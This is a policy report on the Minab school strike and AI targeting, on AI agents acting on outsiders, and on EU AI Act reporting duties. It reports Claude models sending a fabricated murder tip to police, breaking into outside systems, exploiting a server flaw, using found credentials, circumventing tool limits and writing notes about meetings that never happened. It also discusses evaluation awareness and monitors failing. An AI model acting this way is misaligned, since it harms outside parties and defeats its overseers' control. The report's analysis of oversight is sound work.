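Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, because the reported error there was about who was using a building, and software that recognises tanks in photographs is not designed to determine that.

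### Did AI contribute?

According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's unpublished report attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. Palantir denies that its software was at fault. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

These claims don't necessarily conflict, because software can work as designed while staff trust it too much. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab alongside two US strikes in Afghanistan that together killed at least 52 people, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021.

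The public evidence that outdated data played a role is much stronger than the evidence that AI did. A planner using the same database without Maven could have chosen the same building. To show that AI contributed, an investigator would need evidence that it had, for example, moved the school up a target list, hidden a warning or led a reviewer to skip a check.

### One target every 86 seconds

With Maven's help, the US-Israeli campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is one target every

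86,400 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds.

Each target could have been reviewed for longer than this, because many people work at once. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each could have spent 72 minutes on every target it handled. Planners also prepare targets before a war begins. If they had finished 800 of the 1,000 beforehand, the same 50 teams could have spent six hours on each of the other 200. The Pentagon hasn't published how many teams it used or how many targets they prepared in advance, so outsiders can't calculate the real review time.

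The school was hit on the first morning, so it was probably on a target list before the war started. According to The Decoder, CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the operation, though it is unclear whether it used target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. If planners had days or weeks, lack of time on February 28 is a weak explanation for the error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

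Time pressure could matter more later in a war, as planners use up the targets they prepared in advance. The campaign struck 13,000 targets in its first month, about one every 200 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and that mistakes would follow.

### US policy on human judgment

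US policy does not require a person to approve every use of force by an autonomous weapon. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in January 2023, requires the systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

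The directive doesn't set a minimum review time, and what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility makes sense for a ship's missile defences, which may have only seconds to fire, but it is less helpful for deciding whether an analyst should spend two minutes or two hours reviewing a building that has stood in the same place for decades.

The directive is also limited to weapons, while Maven gives information and recommendations to people who choose targets, so software can shape most of a targeting decision without being an autonomous weapon. Under US targeting doctrine, the commander decides what to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. The commander's approval makes someone responsible for the strike, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the date of the photograph.

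### Records that an investigator would need

Investigators could answer most questions about AI's role from records that targeting software can create automatically.

| Record | What it would show | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The images and reports behind the target, with their dates | Whether the label was out of date | What the building looked like, but not what analysts saw |
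| Warnings displayed, and who dismissed them | Whether staff knew the data were old | Only what sources reveal |
| The recommendation, with the software and model versions | Whether AI proposed the school, ranked it or merely displayed it | Only what sources reveal |
| When each reviewer opened and closed the file | How long people spent on it | Only what sources reveal |
| Who approved the strike, when and on what grounds | Who was responsible, and what they believed | Only what sources reveal |
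| The assessment of damage afterward | When the military knew it had hit a school | Part of it, from witnesses and video |

Review times can be misleading. A file may stay open for an hour while the analyst is away, and a commander who approves in 30 seconds may be relying on a week of good work by others. Times for the whole chain would be more informative than the commander's alone.

### How outsiders reconstruct a strike

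Outside investigators infer what happened from the damage. PolitiFact explains that Bellingcat confirmed where the Minab video was filmed by comparing features in it with satellite images. The missile's shape and fragments found at the site pointed to a Tomahawk. Older satellite images showed when the building had changed. The Associated Press (2026) also used human rights reports and interviews with people inside and outside Iran.

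These methods can establish what hit a building and what the building was, but not what was on an analyst's screen. Everything public about the 2019 note, the ignored warnings and the alleged overreliance on AI comes from people with inside knowledge, many of them anonymous, who may want to protect their own agency or blame another.

A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Investigators submitted findings to CENTCOM in April, according to CNN, and an official said the delay afterward was needed to examine failures that went back years. On May 19, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary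 Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the investigation's report until after the November 3 elections. On November 26, 271 days after the strike, the report was still unpublished.

The detection lag was therefore short for the military but extremely long for the public. A complicated inquiry can justify some of that delay, but the military could have published the warnings and the age of the data while it was still investigating who was to blame.

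### The provider's view

Anthropic's AI model Claude was running inside Maven at the time, according to press reports cited by The Decoder. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

Providers generally know less than deployers about how people use their systems, and military secrecy makes that gap much wider. Suppose Claude had summarised the file on the school and left out the age of the imagery. Anthropic would want to test for that mistake and correct it, since the model might repeat it in other files. But without the prompt, the documents and the answer, its engineers wouldn't know about the mistake. If Claude had not been involved, they couldn't show that either.

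Claude may not have been the only model in use. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), the US government said in a lawsuit that it had used Grok, from Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran. A provider can know that its model is on a military network without knowing which tasks the model performs.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep suppliers out of live operations. Prompts and outputs could reveal the next targets, the sources of intelligence and the limits of what the military knows. Most of a supplier's engineers have no security clearance, and a permanent connection to the company would give hackers another way in. Commanders also don't want a private company to be able to change or switch off a system during a battle.

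These reasons are much stronger during an operation than after it. Months later, a few engineers with security clearances could examine a suspected model error on a military network. The military could also send the provider a reconstructed example with invented names and places. Neither arrangement would give the provider a say in what the military attacks.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

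In a civilian-harm assessment, military staff compare reports of deaths with strike records and imagery to judge whether their own forces were probably responsible. The same specialists can help planners before a strike, for example by keeping records of schools and hospitals near likely targets. The Pentagon's main centre for this work is the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which US law established in 2022.

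The Trump administration has cut these offices severely. A US official told PBS NewsHour that staff cuts had shrunk the Pentagon office for preventing civilian casualties by 90% and its counterpart at the Middle East command by two-thirds, according to a transcript from WHYY. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the centre had let most of its employees go, had abandoned a database of records, and was building an AI assistant to speed up the work.

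An AI assistant could help the remaining staff sort reports, but losing a records database seriously hampers both the staff and the assistant. Investigators need past cases to check whether the same kind of mistake keeps happening and whether the assistant's assessments are any good.

A fully staffed office might not have prevented the strike on the school. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the centre, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards" and that planners commonly relied on outdated imagery. That practice predates the cuts, but the cuts left fewer specialists whose job was to question it.

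Even a working assessment office can be slow and incomplete. After US strikes in Iraq in early 2024, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that machine-learning software from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths, notes that reports put the number of civilians killed at up to three, and that the Pentagon later acknowledged one casualty. Even when the military acknowledges harm, investigators can't tell whether the software contributed to it unless someone has kept a record of what the software recommended.

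### Proposals for logging and review

The United States has already endorsed part of the case for better records. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI, which dozens of other countries have joined. The declaration calls for data sources and documentation that a country's own defence personnel can audit. It is not legally binding, and it doesn't call for outsiders to see the records.

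Some targeting experts want the military to connect its databases and automatically compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps, the Los Angeles Times reported. Such a check might have flagged the school's play area. But public maps can be wrong, and an enemy could mark a missile depot as a school, so when the sources disagree, a person should review the target instead of the system automatically removing it from the list.

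Lewis wants the military to assess the effects of operations that involve AI, because otherwise it can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

One objection to detailed logs is that an enemy who obtained them could learn how US forces find targets and how to hide from them. This is a good argument against publishing the logs but a weak one against keeping them, since the military already stores equally sensitive intelligence. Inspectors and members of Congress with the right clearances could read the full record, and the public could receive a summary that included the age of the intelligence and whether staff had overridden warnings.

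The other objection is that monitoring would slow targeting down. A mobile launcher may fire and leave within minutes, so people could die during a long review. But recording what the software displayed and when people opened a file takes almost none of their time. Further checks take longer, but analysts can do them for buildings and other fixed targets before a planned campaign. If an analyst needs half an hour to check a fixed target against recent imagery, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours.

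More warnings alone would probably not help, since CNN's sources said staff had already ignored several. A stricter system could block a fixed target from going forward if its imagery was more than a year old, unless a named officer recorded a reason for the exception. Officers in a hurry might enter the same vague reason every time, so someone outside the targeting team would have to review the exceptions and be able to suspend their use.

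## AI agents that act on outsiders through software

After the Minab strike, outsiders knew what had happened but could not see the records that would show AI's role. When an AI agent acts through a web browser, the company running it can keep a complete record, but the people affected may not know that an AI was involved, or even that anything happened. In July 2026, an AI model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. The company running the model took more than two months to notice, and the police learned of it only from the company.

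### Acting without a body

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. With a browser, the model reads a web page and produces a command, such as "type this in the second box" or "press Submit". Another program carries out the command and shows the model the resulting page. The company running the agent can save a transcript of what the model read, wrote and did. An agent can also send requests directly to other software through an application programming interface (API), which may let it adjust a thermostat, unlock a door or start a machine in a factory.

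Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to manage a block of holiday flats, and the guest in flat 12 reports that she is locked out. The agent confuses 12 with 21 and books a locksmith, who drills out the wrong lock. The transcript contains the mistake, but only the landlord or the agent's provider can read it. The locksmith sees an ordinary booking, and the tenant of flat 21 has no reason to suspect that an AI caused the damage to the door.

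### An AI shop manager

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a real case of an agent directing physical work. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. It also asked staff of Andon Labs, an AI testing company that partnered on the project, to restock the shop for an hourly fee.

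The two companies could read the agent's messages to customers, its requests to Andon Labs and its own notes. Its messages to wholesalers also went to Andon Labs, so people handled every physical step and could refuse to carry it out. No outsider could check the account, because the companies that ran the experiment also chose what to publish.

The agent's notes were unreliable. They described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. The agent also reported discussing restocking with an Andon Labs employee, but a real employee pointed out that this person did not exist. An investigator would therefore need records that the agent doesn't write, such as payment data, and statements from the people who did the work. Those people can also help monitor the agent, because they know whether they delivered anything.

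### The false murder tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to fill in and send a form. At 11:27 p.m. the model sent a tip saying it might have information about the case. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name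 and contact fields blank.

The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on October 8, according to Anthropic's report. The police then found the tip in their records. Officials met Anthropic's representatives, and both sides made the case public on October 9.

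In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic detected the false tip 72 days after it was submitted, and the police detected it after 81 days. The department also said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

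Anthropic said it shared the finding as soon as it had finished its technical review, which is a weak reason for the last nine days of delay. The police needed only the time of the submission and a request to disregard it, and the company could have sent the technical explanation later. Still, a warning on the day Anthropic discovered the problem would have shortened the 81-day delay by only nine days, because nobody at the company noticed it for the first 72.

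### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic found the tip while searching for something more serious. In July 2026 it had begun checking whether its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told in the test set-up that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

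That scan missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for a review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The transcripts showed a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. If people had read the flagged transcripts at one minute each, it would have taken

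9,200,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 153,000 hours,

or 74 people working full-time for a year. Some automation was therefore unavoidable, but using Claude to review Claude creates a risk like that of the robot whose safety layer shares its camera. If the model sees nothing wrong with filling in a police form, the reviewer may not either.

The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the four again is limited evidence that the search works. If a search finds each incident with probability r, independently of the others, it finds all four with probability r⁴. Setting r⁴ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 0.47, so a search that missed about half of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so an unfamiliar kind of incident could be harder to find.

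*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic first looked for more break-ins, then extended its review to tests in which it had given Claude internet access on purpose, and then to milder cases. This order was reasonable, since a break-in can do more damage than filling in a form, but it helps explain the 72 days. The model had reached the website with permission and completed a task it had set itself, so a search for break-ins was unlikely to find it.

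### Four kinds of unintended action

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that disclosed the tip, groups the behaviour into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction on data, and using link shorteners to get around limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

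The examples in Bot Mutiny are more serious than the word "unintended" suggests. One model could not reach a university's scientific tool, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. Another used credentials it had found to query a state agency's database without paying the fee. Fortune mentions a second case involving forms, in which a model submitted them to a government website instead of stopping before the last step.

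Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit this explanation, because nothing was blocking Claude. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. If that is right, training Claude to stop at barriers would not have prevented the tip. The more obvious cause was a test that let a model act on random live websites and had an incomplete list of forbidden actions.

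### How Anthropic judged the impact

Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. It considered them much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

That judgment seems correct for the police tip. A detective could have done little with the message, since it contained no name, description or way to contact the sender. But the low impact was partly luck. The same test might have produced a tip describing an identifiable person, and Anthropic would have been just as slow to notice. A company that ranks failures only by the harm they caused will give low priority to harmless failures that could warn it of worse ones.

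Outsiders also can't tell how common such actions are because, as Rijo points out, the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of test runs affected. Ten cases would suggest a frequent problem if they came from 1,000 runs, but a very rare one if they came from 100 million. Anthropic has these totals and could publish them without naming the organisations involved, most of which asked not to be identified or had weaknesses Anthropic did not want to expose.

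In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on its cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking were off, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The figure is still useful because it is public and a body independent of the developer measured it.

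### What the recipients could have known

The Philadelphia police could have worked out that the tip was worthless, since a careful reader might have noticed that it referred to a description the page didn't contain. But people also send police vague and false tips, and nothing in the wording showed that this one came from an AI, let alone Anthropic's. To complain to the company, the police would have had to trace the submission through technical records, and they had no reason to do that for a message marked as spam. They could have used an identifier attached to the agent's request to find out whom to contact.

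Organisations can fail to notice even a break-in. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the three incidents it disclosed on July 30, and that the two it had reached by then had not detected the activity. A small organisation may have no one who reads its server logs, and an agent that uses valid credentials can look like an ordinary user.

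Some recipients are better able to notice unusual activity. Rijo notes that the operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service, contacted Anthropic. The service may have had an advantage because it handles simple requests that are easy to compare, so unusual traffic can stand out. A police department that receives one odd message has nothing similar to compare it with.

AISI ran its own tests, so it could study what the model had been asked to do and what it did next. Recipients have much less information. A website owner, for example, normally sees only the requests that reached the site.

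### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had introduced a real-time monitor before it found the false tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is far better than finding a break-in months later, but the monitor would probably have let the false tip through because the test deliberately gave the model internet access.

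In October the company went further and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also moved some evaluations offline or stopped them, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment and changing how it trains its models. It acknowledged that alignment training alone was not yet enough.

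The internet cutoff is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't require a monitor to recognise a bad action. However, it prevents Anthropic from running some realistic tests of how its models behave on live websites. It also doesn't restrict customers' agents, which still need the web to do their work.

Anthropic also built a tool that blocked every case in the report in the company's own tests. Those tests were necessary but limited, because the engineers could see the cases while building the tool. A better test would use cases the designers had never seen, along with thousands of harmless form submissions to measure false alarms. An outside evaluator could choose both sets. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

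### What the law required Anthropic to disclose

None of the main laws on AI incidents appears to have required Anthropic to tell the police, or anyone else, about the tip.

| Law | Who must be told | What triggers the duty | Did it apply to the tip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophic risk was involved |
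| New York's RAISE Act | The state, within 72 hours | A serious safety incident | No, because it takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | Almost certainly not |
| US state laws on data breaches | The people whose data were exposed | Unauthorised access to certain personal data | No, because the model took no data |

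California's law comes closest. A developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which a small model like Haiku 4.5 may not reach. Even the earlier break-ins probably fell outside the law's definition, since they injured nobody.

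Large developers must also send the California office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Those summaries would be unlikely to include a false tip to the police. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so the public might not have learned of the tip even if Anthropic had been required to report it.

Anthropic nevertheless notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) that the actions had prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

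A high threshold for reporting to the state makes sense, because an emergency office can't investigate every strange form submission. But there is no good reason to apply the same threshold to notifying the recipient. Data-breach laws place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which is often the first to know about a breach. The company running an AI agent may be the only one that knows what the agent did. A simple rule could require that company to notify the owner of a website or machine within a few days of discovering that its agent had submitted false information or used the system without permission. Complying would take little work, because the transcript usually contains the address. But the rule would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed, because a duty that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look sooner.

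### Could agents become harder to monitor?

Anthropic could reconstruct the Philadelphia case because it had a readable transcript. In *Loss of Oversight*, published by AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues asked whether people will still be able to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems this way as the technology changes. They interviewed 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis.

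They examined five sources of evidence about a model. The last column below gives an example of how each could become less useful.

| Source of evidence | What it offers an investigator | A development that could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the model does in tests and in use | Models get better at telling tests from real use |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | The steps a model writes out before it acts | Models do more of their reasoning in a form other than readable text |
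| Internal activity | Measurements of the calculations inside the model | New designs for which existing tools don't work |
| Memory | What an agent keeps from one task to the next | Agents store memories as numbers instead of notes |
| Honesty training | The model's own answers about what it did | Training rewards answers that sound candid, whether or not they are true |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that current oversight rests on foundations that are "likely to erode, absent effective intervention". This is a forecast supported by expert opinion and earlier research, not a measurement of how much oversight has already declined. The 25 interviewees can't represent the whole field, and experts who worry about oversight may be more willing to be interviewed. However, interviewees who work for developers may know about planned designs that outsiders have not seen.

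*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models can recognise a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the gap may have closed. The concern about written reasoning has less evidence behind it and is more of a prediction. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who included researchers from several competing laboratories, called reading this reasoning a useful but fragile way to monitor models, because future training methods or designs could make it less readable.

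If an agent's reasoning became unreadable, its actions would still be on record. Anthropic would still have known that Claude submitted the tip, and when. But it would have had much more trouble working out whether the model was producing an example or trying to deceive the police, and the two would need different remedies.

The study recommends that developers track and report changes in how easily people can oversee their models, design systems to preserve that ability, and invest in new oversight methods in case current ones fail. Developers could start tracking immediately by planting the same set of known failures in the transcripts of each new model, measuring how many their monitors find, and publishing the result. If the share fell from 95% to 80% between two models, outsiders would have a warning before an investigation depended on those monitors.

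## The European Union's duties after a product is sold

The United States divides oversight of AI among separate agencies, while the European Union tried to cover AI with one law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to monitor high-risk AI systems after selling them and to report serious harm. But in July 2026 lawmakers postponed most of these duties until 2027 or 2028 and removed factory machines from the Act's direct scope.

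### Duties for providers and deployers

Two groups of AI systems count as high-risk. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in the law, such as hiring, policing and the safe supply of water and electricity. The second is AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, when the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Many AI medical devices belong to the second group.

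Under Article 12, the provider must build the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people recognise dangerous situations, but for most systems the Act doesn't list which events to record. For example, the maker of the hypothetical pavement robots might never have thought to log a light knock against a white cane.

Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use, rather than simply wait for complaints. Ford could learn of a fatal crash from social media without breaking any US reporting rule, but under a duty like Article 72 it would have had to explain why its monitoring missed the crash.

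Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell both the provider and the authority. This duty is the Act's best way for an authority to learn of failures that caused no harm. For example, a hospital might have to report a robot arm that nearly struck a patient.

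Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The full text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, sets three deadlines. For a provider, the days count from when it becomes aware of the incident.

| What the AI system led to | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
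| A death | 10 days |
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of EU law | 2 days |

The provider must report sooner if it has already found that a causal link exists or is reasonably likely. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, summarises the European Commission's draft guidance on these reports. Under the draft, a disruption is irreversible if, for instance, it requires equipment to be rebuilt, contaminates water or destroys essential records. A 40-minute blackout would not normally count as irreversible, although a US utility has to report a large blackout within an hour.

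### Which duties apply now

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), nicknamed the digital omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026.

| Duty | Sensitive uses | Regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| The deployer's duties (Article 26) | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| The provider's monitoring (Article 72) | August 2, 2026, on paper | August 2, 2026, on paper |
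| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | August 2, 2026, on paper | August 2, 2026, on paper |

The last two rows are open to dispute. The omnibus postponed parts of the Act's Chapter III, but Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the deferral is limited to Chapter III. On a literal reading, providers have therefore had to report serious incidents since August 2026. However, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reports too in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

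The bank's reading is more convincing. Lawmakers postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so no system formally has that status yet. The omnibus also exempts systems put on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterward. That should cover every such system in use today, so probably nobody has to file an Article 73 report yet.

The exemption could last for many years because it applies to a whole model, not just to the units already sold. If a company sells the first unit of a surgical robot in July 2028, it can still sell identical robots in 2035 without taking on the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A major software update would end the exemption, which gives the company a reason to avoid major updates or describe them as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

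### A crushed hand in a factory

Suppose that in March 2029 a factory runs a metal press of a model first sold that January. An AI camera system is meant to stop the press whenever someone reaches in. One night it mistakes a worker's shiny protective sleeve for sheet metal, and the press crushes her hand. She spends three days in hospital, which is enough to count as "serious harm" under the Commission's draft guidance.

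The AI Act as adopted in 2024 would have covered this press directly, so its manufacturer would have had to meet both that Act and the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. The omnibus removed the overlap by leaving machines to the Machinery Regulation, as the law firm Cooley explains. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, says that in principle a manufacturer now avoids a second assessment of the same component.

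In exchange, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by August 2, 2028. The omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect.

| Step after the injury | AI Act | On the list for machinery? |
|---|---|---|
| The camera system has recorded what it detected | Article 12 | Yes |
| The manufacturer keeps the logs it controls | Article 19 | Yes |
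| The factory keeps the logs it controls | Article 26 | No |
| The factory tells the manufacturer | Article 26 | No |
| The manufacturer reports to the authority within 15 days, or 10 if the worker dies | Article 73 | Yes |
| The manufacturer looks for the same fault in other presses | Article 72 | Yes |
| The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days | Article 73 | Yes |

The two omissions come at the start of the chain. The logs may well be on a computer in the factory, and only the factory's staff know about the injury that night.

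Under the AI Act, the factory would have to tell the manufacturer immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If everyone used all the time allowed, the authority would act by about day 23 (1 + 15 + 7). Without the factory's duty to report, the delay would have no upper limit. If the factory had a local contractor adjust the camera and mentioned the injury to the manufacturer two months later, the authority might not act until day 82.

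Other laws fill part of the gap. EU workplace-safety law makes employers report accidents under national rules, so a labour inspector may visit the next morning. But the inspector is mainly concerned with the employer, and countries differ in whether the news reaches the officials who supervise the manufacturer. The Machinery Regulation itself requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to keep data on their safety decisions for a year. The Commission could also require presses to alert the manufacturer after any impact, so that the manufacturer relies less on a phone call.

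Losing reports of near misses is more serious. Suppose the camera had missed another worker's sleeve in February, but he had pulled his arm out in time. Article 73 would not have applied because nobody was hurt. Article 26 could have required the factory to stop the press and warn the authority, but the Commission doesn't have to apply that article to machinery.

### What counts as a causal link

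The Commission's draft uses a "but for" test for direct causes, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). Under this test, an AI system directly caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

That test works for a robot arm that hits someone, but not for a safety component. Without the camera system, the press would still have crushed the worker's hand. Taken literally, the test would clear almost any safety device that failed to prevent an injury. The final guidance should state that the comparison is with what would have happened if the camera system had worked properly.

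The provider also has to report harm that is only indirectly linked to its system, such as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. In the TruDi surgery cases, a similar rule would have made it harder for a company to cite the surgeon's role as a reason not to report.

The draft excludes harm from uses that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Suppose workers had taped over one of the press's two cameras because it kept stopping production. The manufacturer might call this misuse, but workers often disable guards that slow them down, so it was foreseeable. But the manufacturer is the first to decide whether a use was foreseeable, and if it wrongly decides not to report the harm, an authority can't correct the decision without a report.

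It is also unclear whether the press counts as high-risk. That depends on whether machinery law requires an outside assessment. The relevant category covers machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but industry representatives cited by the consultancy IBF Solutions say the meaning of this phrase has not been finally settled. If the category excludes models that stop learning before delivery, the new reporting duty may not apply to them.

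### What the authority can order

The authority can demand documents, data and access to the software in the press, and it can inspect the factory without notice. It can order the manufacturer to correct the fault, stop selling the press, or withdraw or recall presses already sold. These powers come from the EU's general law on market surveillance, so they still apply to machinery. To order a recall, the authority has to show a serious risk, which may be easier than explaining exactly why the camera mistook a sleeve for metal.

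Article 73 also protects evidence by forbidding the provider to alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation before it has told the authority. Freshfields gives examples from the draft, such as replacing the components involved or changing the log files. This need not cause a long delay in urgent repairs, because the provider only has to inform the authority first. If 300 other presses have the same fault and someone else could lose a hand, the provider could send a short notice, save a copy of the old software and update every press the same day.

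### Medical devices, utilities and vehicles

The AI Act gives way to other laws to a different extent for each kind of product.

| System | Where a report of an injury goes | The AI Act's own duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI medical device | The device authority, under EU device law | Logs, monitoring and the hospital's duties from August 2028; incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights |
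| AI safety component in a waterworks | The authority under the AI Act, unless the supplier already reports under an equivalent law | All, from December 2027 |
| Factory machine | To be settled in the new machinery rules | None of those above |
| Automated car | The authorities under vehicle law | None of those above |

For medical devices, this avoids duplicate reports without leaving an obvious gap. EU device law sets its own reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days, and the 15-day deadline is half as long as the usual US one. The law also requires manufacturers to report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which could reveal a pattern that no single patient's case would show.

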